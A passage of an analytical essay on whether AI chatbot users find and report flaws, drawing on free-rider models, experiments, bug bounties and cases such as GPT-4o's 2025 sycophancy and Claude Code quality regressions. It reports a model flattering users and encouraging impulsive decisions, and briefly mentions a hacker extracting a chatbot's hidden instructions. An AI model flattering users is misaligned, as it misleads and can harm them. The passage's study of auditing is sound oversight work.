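If g is $5,000 and F is $10,000, the flaw rate rises from 2 percent with one user to 2.8 percent with two and 3.7 percent with ten, and approaches 4 percent as the number of users grows. A user in a large crowd thinks there is about an even chance that someone else will test the chatbot. This halves the value of her own test, so flaws have to be twice as common before she will consider testing.

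Penalties work a little better in a crowd than with one user, where a higher penalty reduced auditing but left the flaw rate unchanged. Doubling the penalty F to $20,000 would lower the crowd's flaw rate from 4 to 2.7 percent. It would also lower the chance of an audit from 50 to 25 percent, and each user would still expect to lose $20.

The calculation keeps the earlier assumptions of perfect tests, free publication and identical users. It also holds g/F constant as the number of users grows, which is doubtful. If repairs cost a fixed sum while a scandal loses the developer more sales the more customers it has, g/F shrinks as the product grows. At a g/F of 0.05, the flaw rate would be only 2.1 percent, even though the chance of an audit would be only 5 percent. But if the main gain from a hasty release is extra revenue from every user, g may grow as fast as F. People in Rauhut and Junker's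 laboratory game also reacted less sharply to penalties than this kind of theory predicts, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

### Flaws that users notice by accident

A parent may notice a wrong dose in a model's answer without meaning to test the model. Suppose that each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing a certain flaw in ordinary use. A thousand users will almost certainly all miss it, but the chance that everyone misses it falls to 37 percent with a million users and to about 1 in 22,000 with ten million. Free-riding does not prevent this kind of discovery, because nobody has to decide to spend time looking for the flaw.

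But accidental detection weakens the motive for deliberate testing. If A is the chance that nobody notices the flaw by accident, a user in the volunteer's dilemma is indifferent about auditing when c = qL × A × (1 − p)^(N−1). As A falls, users audit less, and the overall chance that the flaw goes unfound stays at roughly c/qL, or 10 percent. With these numbers, growth does not improve detection until the chatbot has about 2.3 million users. Beyond that, the chance that nobody finds the flaw by accident is below 10 percent, and no user has a reason to audit. With five million users, it is 0.7 percent. Growth therefore eventually improves detection, but only of flaws that people can see.

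The calculation overstates the value of accidental detection. It assumes that everyone who notices the flaw will publish it, although users have little to gain from doing so. If only one in a hundred of them report it, the chatbot needs 100 million users to reach the odds that a million would otherwise give. The calculation also leaves out timing. An audit can find the flaw in the first week, but by the time a user finds it by accident, it has often hurt that user and perhaps many others.

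The number of users who could notice a flaw may also be much smaller than the total user base. If the chatbot gets doses wrong only for a rare kidney disease, only users who ask about that disease can encounter the error. Some flaws, such as a slight tendency to recommend one manufacturer's drugs, cannot be detected from any single conversation. Each user's chance of noticing such a flaw is close to zero, and adding more users barely helps.

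### When some users have more at stake

The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965, before the volunteer's dilemma was introduced, that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good and are less likely to obtain any of it. Bergstrom and colleagues quote this conclusion, and the volunteer's dilemma leads to the same one when all users are identical. But a chatbot's users include hospitals as well as parents, and a hospital may have reason to test it whatever the parents do.

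In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes who does the work when people differ. He had programmers and system administrators in mind, and he distinguishes three cases by how individual efforts combine.

| Case | What reliability depends on | An example from auditing | Who determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's effort | Users try different questions and pool the answers | The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost |
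| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Clinics share a chatbot and patient records, and each must check its own settings | The party with the lowest ratio |
| Best shot | The largest effort | One thorough audit finds everything that lesser ones would | The party with the highest ratio |

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Suppose that each evening of testing halves the chance that a flaw goes unfound. A parent has $200 at stake and values an evening at $20. A hospital group that uses the same chatbot has $200,000 at stake and pays its staff $200 for an evening. A parent acting alone would test for just under three evenings. The hospital group would test for a little more than nine, which leaves a 0.14 percent chance of missing the flaw. Another evening of testing would then be worth about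 14 cents to a parent, far less than the $20 value of her time, so no parent tests.

This is good for the parents, but it is still not the best arrangement. If there are 10,000 parents, about 16 evenings of testing would be best for them and the hospital together. The parents should also do the testing, because their time costs less. Varian proves more generally that, in the total-effort case, the parties put in too little effort and sometimes the wrong party does the work.

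He also considers what happens if one party can act first while the others watch. A party with a lot at stake may then deliberately do nothing so that the others have to do the work, and reliability either stays the same or falls. The hospital would not try this, because it would save about $1,900 in staff time but face an expected loss of about $29,000 if it relied on the parents' three evenings of testing. Two hospitals with similar stakes might well try it on each other.

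In Varian's model, a larger user base can raise or lower reliability. Adding identical users leaves the total effort unchanged, although the amount that would be best for everyone keeps rising. Adding users who differ in how easily they can test improves reliability in the total-effort case, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who finds testing very easy. It reduces reliability in the weakest-link case, because the crowd is also more likely to include someone careless. For the dosing chatbot, one hospital therefore matters more than another 10,000 parents, provided the hospital's work helps everybody. A hospital that tests only the drugs it prescribes, or keeps the results to itself, does nothing for the parents.

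Battaglini and Palfrey reach a similar conclusion in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* for users who know their own costs but not other people's. As the group grows, the chance that someone volunteers may rise or fall, but the average member's welfare always rises. In very large groups, everyone does about as well as the person with the lowest possible cost. If a few nurses could audit the chatbot for $5, each user's expected loss would approach $5 as the group grew, instead of staying at $20. Growth didn't help identical users because they all had the same cost.

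Some audits need many contributors. To learn whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men, a campaign might need 500 people of each sex to donate their conversations. Battaglini and Palfrey (*Organizing for Collective Action*, 2024) study groups that succeed only if a certain fraction of members take part. They find that in very large groups, success becomes either nearly certain or nearly impossible, depending on how quickly the required fraction shrinks as the group grows. A simple organisation of volunteers is close to the best possible arrangement for large groups. In groups of limited size, good organisation can help substantially where unorganised members would usually fail.

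### Easy facts and hard facts

People can also audit with partial effort, a possibility the volunteer's dilemma leaves out. In Ginzburg's (2025) *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, a purely theoretical paper about voters, each person chooses how much effort to spend looking for a fact and, if she finds it, passes it on to her contacts. When people have more contacts, each of them searches less but has more people to hear from. Whether this makes them more or less likely to learn the fact depends on the kind of fact.

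In equilibrium, a person's chance of never learning the fact is 1/(v × h), where v is what the fact is worth to her. If she has not found the fact yet, h is her chance of finding it with a little more effort, divided by the cost of that effort. Easy facts tend to turn up early, so h falls as the search goes on. Hard facts need a lot of preparation before any result is likely, so h rises. More contacts reduce everybody's effort, so people stop earlier in the search, when h is higher for an easy fact and lower for a hard one. As a result, more people end up informed about easy facts and fewer about hard ones. If h is constant, as in the hospital example where every evening halves the remaining risk, extra contacts make no difference.

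Ginzburg suggests that well-connected voters will know more about how a politician voted but less about whether he is corrupt. Similarly, a well-connected chatbot user base would quickly learn about one wrong dose of a common painkiller, but not whether the advice is systematically worse for elderly patients, since finding that out requires a long table of correct doses before anyone can make the first comparison. In his model, polarisation further reduces searching because people with firm preferences have less use for what they might find. Users determined to keep a chatbot, or never to use one, likewise have less reason to investigate it.

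### The informed minority

Users might also discipline a developer without publishing anything. The "informed minority" argument is that a seller who offers everyone the same product, and cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, has to satisfy the careful ones if there are enough of them, so the careless ones get a good product too. A version of this appears in the model by Bashir and colleagues, where safety becomes the better policy for a developer once about 11 percent of users always check.

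The number of careful customers needed to make skipping repairs unprofitable depends on how much the developer saves by skipping them. Suppose each customer brings in $10 and skipping the repairs saves a fixed $3,000. If 300 customers test the chatbot before subscribing and reject it if it is flawed, skipping the repairs no longer pays. Those 300 are 3 percent of 10,000 customers but only 0.03 percent of a million, so as the user base grows, a smaller share of careful customers is enough. If the developer instead saves $1 on every customer, perhaps by running a cheaper model, the share has to be 10 percent at any size.

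As in the model by Bashir and colleagues, each careful customer is tempted to leave the testing to others. The argument also fails if the developer can recognise testers and give them better service than everybody else.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested the argument on software licences, the terms that buyers accept when they install a program. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. That is far below the 10 percent in the example above, though it would be enough in the case with a million customers and a fixed saving. People may take more care over a child's medicine, since licences are dull and rarely affect anyone. But auditing a chatbot takes an evening, much longer than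 the single click needed to open a licence.

### Volunteering in the laboratory

Experiments on group size measure both how likely each person is to volunteer and how likely it is that nobody does. These are easy to confuse, but a large group can have reluctant members and still almost always find a volunteer.

The best-known early research on bystanders measured only individuals. In 1968 the psychologists Darley and Latané staged a seizure and recorded whether a bystander reported it. The groups had two, three or six members, including the victim, and people were less likely to help when they thought more bystanders were present. Kopányi-Peuker notes that each group contained only one real subject, and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. The study therefore cannot show whether a larger group of real bystanders would have left the victim without help.

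In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of two to twelve people play 20 rounds for real money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. She had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia decide once whether to volunteer, with no chance to learn from experience. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. These costs are 50 and 80 percent of the benefit, compared with 10 percent in the dosing example. The predictions in the table come from the formulas above.

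| Group size (number of groups) | Cost | Individuals who volunteer, predicted | Observed | Groups with no volunteer, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (33) | €5 | 29% | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| 3 (32) | €8 | 11% | 20% | 72% | 59% |
| 15 (6) | €5 | 5% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 15 (6) | €8 | 2% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| 39 (1) | €5 | 2% | 23% | 49% | 0% |
| 39 (1) | €8 | 0.6% | 23% | 80% | 0% |
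| 103 (1) | €5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 0% |
| 92 (1) | €8 | 0.2% | 18% | 80% | 0% |

Individual volunteering did not fall steadily with group size, and in the largest groups it was many times higher than predicted. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. There were only 16 such groups, four of them with more than 15 people, but the individual decisions in them support the same conclusion. If each person volunteers 20 percent of the time regardless of group size, a group of three will have no volunteer about half the time, a group of 15 about 4 percent of the time, and a group of 39 almost never.

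The large groups succeeded but duplicated work. In the biggest group, about 22 of the 103 people each gave up €5 when one person's €5 would have been enough for everyone. The group still earned 90 percent of the maximum possible. With audits, if 22 people each spend an evening on the same test, they waste 21 evenings unless they happen to ask different questions.

Goeree and colleagues explain the results with "quantal response", a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes or act on motives the experimenter can't see. Even a small amount of such noise makes it nearly certain that someone in a large enough group will volunteer. Ginzburg offers a related explanation in which, if contributing takes some attention and can go wrong, adding players may raise or lower the chance of success, depending on how effort turns into results.

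Participants' own explanations fit both self-interest and free-riding. Those who volunteered mostly told Kopányi-Peuker that they wanted to be sure of earning something, and those who did not volunteer said they expected others to. People with a background in economics volunteered less. She warns that repetition might bring behaviour closer to the theory, or leave a few people doing all the volunteering. Goeree and colleagues ran their experiment for 20 rounds, and large groups still did not fail as the theory predicts, but their largest groups had only twelve members.

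### Volunteering at work

The laboratory task was to press a button, but Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, used real work that is closer to an audit. They hired almost 2,800 people through a German online labour market to rate 30 comments from an internet forum for tone and hate speech. The job took most of them between 8 and 16 minutes and paid €0.90. The workers then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If anyone volunteered, every member would get another €0.90. Nobody could see whether a teammate had already volunteered.

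Among workers who knew that their team had exactly 3, 30 or 300 members, 54.5, 53.9 and 53.9 percent volunteered, respectively. The rates were almost the same among workers who knew only a range, such as 200 to 400. At these rates, about one in ten three-person teams would have no volunteer, while a team of 30 would practically always have at least one.

The workers did respond to incentives. In a comparison group that could earn the bonus only by doing the extra work themselves, 68 percent agreed to do it, compared with 27 percent in a group offered no bonus. The chance to free-ride reduced volunteering by about 15 percentage points, whether workers could free-ride on two people or on 299.

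Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, repeated the team part of the experiment with 1,754 workers and found volunteering rates of 51 to 55 percent. They also asked them how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer. The average answer was 61 percent in teams of three, where the true figure was 76 percent, and about 70 percent in larger teams, where the true figure was practically 100 percent. Many workers therefore thought their own contribution mattered more than it did.

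Workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues think that people who expect others to help do not want to look selfish, to the employer or to themselves. It could also be that people first decide to volunteer and then assume that others will do the same.

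Both explanations limit how far the result applies to AI users. An employer asked each worker directly, just after she had finished an identical task, and she only had to accept. Nobody asks chatbot users to do an audit, so a parent, for example, has to think of the idea herself, design the questions and find somewhere to publish the answers, and no one will think less of her if she doesn't. The rate among users is surely far below 50 percent, although these experiments did not measure how far below.

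### People who want to be the one

A large user base may bring scrutiny even if only a small share of users are willing to audit. Bergstrom and colleagues looked for people who would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. In their experiment, all but one member of a group received $10, and anyone who received it could give up $1 or $4 so that the person left out would end up with as much as the donor. Only the first volunteer paid. People had 30 seconds to decide and could choose to volunteer at the first possible instant, which makes sense mainly for someone who wants to be the one who pays.

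| | Volunteered at the first instant | Would not help even as the only possible donor |
|---|---|---|
| $1, anonymous | 22% | 21% |
| $1, donor named to the room | 36% | 17% |
| $4, anonymous | 15% | 40% |
| $4, donor named to the room | 19% | 42% |

The share of people who volunteered at the first instant did not vary detectably with group size, which ranged from two to eight, as one would expect if those people don't care whether someone else is available. But the share who never volunteered was higher in larger groups. When helping cost $4, about 40 percent of people who were the only possible donor never volunteered, compared with about 60 percent of those who shared the role with at least two others. Public recognition raised eager volunteering noticeably when helping was cheap, but only slightly when it was expensive.

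If a constant share of users are eager in this way, the problem of large groups disappears for any task that one person can do. Even if only one user in a thousand were eager, a group of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no eager volunteer. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people help explain the success of Wikipedia, Linux and the bone marrow registry, whose donors go through a painful procedure even though others could usually take their place.

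A volunteer auditor must be willing to do the work and able to recognise a wrong dose and show that the chatbot gives it repeatedly. If one user in 10,000 would gladly spend evenings on this, one in 100 has the knowledge, and the two traits are unrelated, only one user in a million has both. A chatbot with a million users would then have a 37 percent chance of having no such user, while one with ten million would almost certainly have at least one.

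## What do users find and report without being paid?

Cases in which users investigated a system unprompted are a better guide to unpaid auditing than experiments that ask people to volunteer. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing and explain why it can catch harms that experts miss. Some harms appear only when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, began producing racist and misogynistic messages in less than a day, though its users helped cause the harm as well as expose it. Testers may also lack the cultural background to recognise a harm or know where to look for it. Hiring a crowd doesn't fully solve this, because the workers may not resemble the system's users, and they do assigned tasks outside their normal routines.

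An everyday audit starts when somebody notices something odd. Other people hear about it, they propose and test explanations, and ideally the developer fixes the problem. For example, small business owners worked together to investigate whether Yelp's review filter was biased against firms that did not buy advertising.

"Everyday" is a loose description of some of the people involved, because they had professional skill as well as a personal stake. For example, a programmer discovered that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", and a researcher found that Google's advertisements linked her own name with an arrest record.

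### Four campaigns on Twitter

Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 17,984 posts from four campaigns for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). One campaign was about Twitter's image cropping. Another was about ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's photographs, often offensively, to expose biases in a widely used set of training images. In the third, users of Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as eighteenth-century paintings, complained that it made people of colour look European. The last was about the Apple Card, a credit card that some couples said gave husbands much higher limits than wives.

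| Campaign | People | Posts | Posted more than once | Posts on busiest day | Most common kind of post | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image cropping | 10,160 | 11,323 | 5.9% | 3,378 | Emotional reaction (69%) | Twitter dropped the algorithm eight months later |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 2,813 | 13.7% | 617 | Evidence (52%) | ImageNet lost about 600,000 images |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 1,440 | 10.3% | 102 | Evidence (73%) | An apology in the app's description, but no fix |
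| Apple Card | 1,687 | 2,408 | 12.7% | 595 | Sharing news and alerting others (85%) | A regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |

The great majority of participants in every campaign posted only once. Three of the campaigns had a burst of activity and then a long period with fewer posts. Of the posts about image cropping, 30 percent appeared on one day, three days after the first complaint. Complaints about Portrait AI came in slowly over 20 months.

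The accounts that posted most were rarely the ones that drew the most likes and retweets. Li and colleagues listed the top ten accounts on each measure for each campaign, and in three of the campaigns only one account was on both lists. In the cropping campaign, the most prolific accounts had a median of 839 followers, compared with 7,374 for those with the most likes and retweets.

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that one person's act is enough. On a social network, different people can supply the time, the knowledge and the audience that an audit needs, but the audit may then fail if any of these people is missing.

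Portrait AI's critics seem to have lacked an audience. They posted about 1,040 pieces of evidence, nearly as many as the roughly 1,100 about image cropping, based on Li and colleagues' percentages. The Apple Card campaign produced only about 90 pieces, but Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak took part, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. Li and colleagues conclude that spreading the news and expressing outrage are especially important for getting a response.

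That conclusion is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish it, especially since Li and colleagues chose them partly for their visibility. Portrait AI also appears to have had a single developer, who may have found repairs harder than Twitter did. Many of its users posted their portraits without meaning to audit anything. The counts are approximate, because software sorted most of the posts and its labels matched those of human coders 88 percent of the time.

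### A class audits an image generator

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what users can do with better tools. They built a website for auditing Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The site shows the pictures from two descriptions side by side, examples of earlier audits, and the topics other people have covered. Users report in a fixed format what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

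The participants were 45 students from two classes at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, they audited the model for 40 minutes, then filled in a survey and discussed the experience. They could continue using the site's forum for three weeks.

Participants wrote 164 reports, and 74 percent of these compared pictures generated from different prompts. One student noticed a problem with the pictures of "Pakistani people" only after comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were visibly better in quality. A user who had asked only for pictures of Pakistani people would probably not have noticed it.

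The reports covered a narrow range of problems. Of the 205 labels students used to identify who was affected, 37 percent referred to race and 32 percent to gender. Nobody labelled a report as concerning both education and disability, or both age and sexual orientation. Examples helped students get started, but those who read many often submitted close variations.

Participation fell after the session ended. During the three voluntary weeks, 17 of the 45 students posted 62 comments on 43 of the reports. Seven of the nine most active commenters had filed only one or two reports each, and several said they preferred discussing other people's findings to making their own. Ordinary users may participate even less, since the students had just spent an afternoon or so learning about the subject with their classmates.

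Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living then read the results. They valued the explanations of who might suffer and why, and a box that reporters could tick if the harm was relevant to their own identity. Several also found commenters' surprise useful. One said it showed how people might react if somebody posted the picture on Twitter and the press picked it up. Paying attention to surprise helps a company set priorities, but it favours embarrassing flaws over harmful ones that surprise nobody.

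Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues asked 84 paid crowd workers to check them, and on average about 80 percent of the workers asked about a report could understand why the reporter saw a harm. For a few reports, most of the workers could not, although everyone on the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to minorities with few members among the workers. The practitioners judged reports about a model that was not their own and said what they would do with them. The study did not test whether such reports lead to repairs.

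### Why people bother, and what they overlook

The models of auditing start from personal harm, which clearly motivated the Yelp business owners and the Apple Card applicants. But harm leads to complaints only if the people harmed recognise it and are able to complain about the product. Personal harm is a weak motive when a flaw is pleasant, as when an AI model flatters its users.

Group identity extends users' concern to people like themselves. Deng and colleagues think that group identity and a sense of community did much to motivate their students. In an earlier trial with 11 members of the public, however, only one drew on personal experience before the researchers suggested it. Identity also directs people's attention to the categories they already use to describe themselves. It helps people with a rare disease less, since they may not know one another.

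Many people uploaded pictures of themselves to ImageNet Roulette because they were curious what label they would get. Such curiosity can produce a lot of evidence quickly, but it fades, and a developer's next update may bring a flaw back after people have stopped looking. Curiosity is also unlikely to draw people to slow, repetitive work, such as checking hundreds of drug doses against a reference book.

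Some people gain status from what they discover. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in 2025, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted its hidden instructions and compared them with those of its replacement (Fortune, 2025). Discoveries like this earn admiration because they are hard to make but easy to understand. A finding that a model is slightly less accurate for older patients is harder to show off, and confirming someone else's result brings less credit than reporting it first.

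Angry users get a company's attention, as the cropping campaign showed. People are angriest when they feel that something they relied on has become worse, so angry complaints leave out flaws that were there from the start. Anger also encourages people to guess at motives. Fortune reported on 24 April 2026 that users angry about a decline in Anthropic's coding tool that year complained of feeling "gaslit".

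These motives are partly guesswork, because few people explain why they posted, and one person may have several at once. But none of them gives a user a strong reason to look for a dull, gradual flaw that affects strangers.

### From noticing to publishing

A user who notices a fault can keep quiet, tell the developer or tell the public. Each choice produces different information.

Many reports fail because users cannot describe what is wrong. All 11 people in Deng and colleagues' earlier trial struggled to say which part of a picture was harmful and why. Even with a structured form, the students explored an average of five sets of descriptions for every report they submitted. A developer might have learned from the unsuccessful searches where the model worked well, but the reports left those searches out.

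Reporting a fault properly to the developer can take persistence. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a reply asks the user to reproduce the problem in a new chat, copy the session's identifier and describe the fault through a feedback command. It then asks the user to open a support request that includes the identifier and post the case number on the forum. These steps help engineers trace a recurring fault, but a user who cannot reproduce a rare one cannot complete them.

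Public complaints put pressure on the developer and warn other users, but they often lack the technical details that an engineer needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts its engineers' access to conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. This protects privacy, but even many public complaints may not give the engineers a conversation to examine. Private feedback gives them one, but other users learn nothing from it unless the company acts or publishes.

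### The flattering ChatGPT update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model praised users' ideas uncritically, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage, user feedback and other internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

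Detecting the sycophancy in GPT‑4o took about three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints from users and experts. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of public complaints from the effect of its own monitoring, so the detection cannot be attributed to users alone.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

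Users may also have helped to cause the flaw. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The ratings were free and plentiful, but they measured whether people liked an answer, and people often like flattery. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the hacker who compared the hidden instructions could not have found the main problem there, because it arose in training, which no outsider could inspect.

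### A month of intermittent errors in Claude

Anthropic was slow to recognise a fault that its users reported in August 2025. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a bug introduced on 5 August sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Some users soon complained of worse answers, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. By then, two more bugs had appeared. A routine change on 29 August made the first bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

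Anthropic corrected the original error on 4 September, 30 days after introducing it, though the fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. The company's engineers found the causes of the symptoms users had reported. On 12 September, complaints about an older model, Opus 3, led the engineers to undo one of the faulty changes in that model too.

Internal tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its overall scores stayed respectable. Users' reports were confusing because after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some people therefore had serious trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

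A bug that affects few users is hard to detect from complaints. Suppose 100,000 people use a model each day and 1,000 of them complain for ordinary reasons. That number will typically vary by about 30 by chance. If a bug affects 0.8 percent of users and one in twenty of those complains, it adds only 40 complaints a day. If it affects 16 percent, it adds 800, which is easy to notice. With ten times as many users, the smaller bug would add 400 complaints against a typical variation of about 100. A larger user base therefore makes small bugs easier to detect, but only for someone who can count all the complaints, usually the developer.

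### A customer publishes its own analysis

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again complained that it had become worse. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analyzed her team's records and published the results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The records were 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions the model takes, such as reading a file or running a command. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. She concluded that it could not be trusted with complex engineering, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

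Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

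The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had announced within the product, and a spokesperson also pointed to the public list of updates, according to Fortune's report of 14 April (2026). Users therefore mainly had to persuade Anthropic that the change was a mistake. The bug was harder to find. It got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the tool, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found its effect only by running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately enabled it to find and fix the problems.

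As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, Laurenzo's analysis was only partly right. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she reported closely match the company's account, but that the account does not confirm all her claims. She dated the decline to February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that a February change had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Users can carefully measure what they receive and still misjudge what is happening inside the system.

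Like a hospital among the chatbot's users, she had far more at stake than a single parent. Her team had already produced the records in the course of its work, which probably made the audit much less work. She also had a reason to publish that the simple models leave out. A company that has built its work around a tool may prefer getting it fixed to abandoning it, and public criticism can help get it fixed.

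### Complaints without a matching fault

Public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, increased after the company launched a new model in September 2025, although its staff's own use and its main product statistics showed no obvious decline. Tibo (2025) recounts in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that engineers spent a week working only on the complaints. They moved all internal use to the setup customers had and rebuilt the feedback command so they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

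They found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and long conversations lost quality each time Codex summarised them to save space. A bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. People had also been attaching more outside tools to Codex, which may have made it less reliable.

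The number of complaints was therefore a poor guide to the size of the fault, though complaints were still useful for finding real faults. Complaints can also lead to more complaints, because a user who has read that a model is getting worse may blame it for a failure she would have ignored a month earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated themselves, both had an interest in finding innocent explanations, and outsiders could not repeat most of their tests.

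### Are millions of users enough?

We cannot tell from these cases what share of flaws users find, and choosing more famous cases would not help. Flaws that everyone missed leave no campaigns or company reports to study.

The problems in the recent cases were also relatively easy for users to notice. In each, people believed a familiar product had changed, so they could compare it with what they remembered. Programmers find out quickly whether code works. Even so, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update that caused an outcry. Users reacted to a sudden increase in flattery, and a constant, moderate level might have attracted much less attention.

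Almost no individual user can detect a small decline in a model's performance. Suppose a model normally completes 70 percent of a user's programming tasks and an update reduces this to 67 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the user would need about 3,800 comparable tasks from before the update and as many from after it. Laurenzo's team had thousands of sessions, but most users don't have that many, and their tasks vary too much for a fair comparison.

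Researchers could estimate how many flaws users miss by comparing what users and professional testers find independently. If users found 20 flaws in a model, testers found 10, and four flaws were on both lists, then users found 40 percent of what the testers found. If that rate held for all flaws, there would be about 50 in total, and users would have missed 30. Since flaws that are easy for users to find are usually easy for testers too, the real total would probably be higher. None of the developers' accounts includes the two lists needed for this calculation.

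## Do bounties and paid crowds solve the free-rider problem?

Unpaid users seldom look for dull or hidden flaws. A developer can encourage people to look for them by offering a bounty, which is a payment for each valid report. Everyone still benefits when the model is repaired, including people who did nothing, but only those who test it can earn the bounty.

### How a prize changes the decision

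With a bounty of B dollars, a user should test when

(her chance of winning) × B + her private benefit > c.

Suppose the developer of the dosing chatbot pays $500 for the first valid report. As before, the chatbot has 10,000 users, an audit costs $20, and the chance of a flaw is 20 percent. A user who tests alone has a 20 percent chance of winning the prize, which is worth $100 on average, and she also avoids an expected loss of $200. If four others test too and all five are equally likely to report first, her chance of winning falls to 4 percent and the prize is worth only $20 to her on average. Testing also no longer reduces her expected loss, because the other four would have protected her anyway. She just breaks even, and a sixth tester would lose money.

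The table adds a bounty to the volunteer's dilemma, under the same assumptions as before. The calculation is for this example and is not a published result.

| Bounty for the first report | Expected number of testers | Value of their time | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | $46 | 10% |
| $100 | 2.7 | $54 | 6.6% |
| $500 | 5.2 | $105 | 0.5% |
| $1,000 | 10.0 | $200 | 0.005% |

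A small bounty does little to solve the free-rider problem, because users who would have tested the model for their own protection hold back when they expect the prize to attract others. A large bounty makes a test nearly certain. But with a $1,000 bounty, ten people spend a total of $200 worth of their evenings competing for a prize that is worth $200 on average, and most of their work is duplicated. The bounty is still a bargain when users together stand to lose $2 million on average.

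Rare flaws require much bigger bounties. If the chance of a flaw is only 1 percent, nobody tests without a bounty. A $500 bounty doesn't change that, because a lone tester would gain $15 on average for $20 worth of work. A $5,000 bounty would attract 2.4 testers on average and leave a 9 percent chance that nobody tests.

Competition for a single prize also gives testers a reason to keep half-finished work to themselves, whereas the Twitter users who investigated image cropping shared theirs. A tester who finds no flaws isn't paid, so the bounty gives her no reason to write up an audit showing that the model is sound. If a bounty produces no reports, outsiders can't tell whether people looked hard and found nothing or didn't look.

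### Evidence from software bounties

The best data on bounties come from software security, not AI. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports and payments for organisations. They found that a tester's chance of finding another flaw in the same software falls quickly with each one she finds. Rewards rise for later finds, but too slowly to offset the lower odds.

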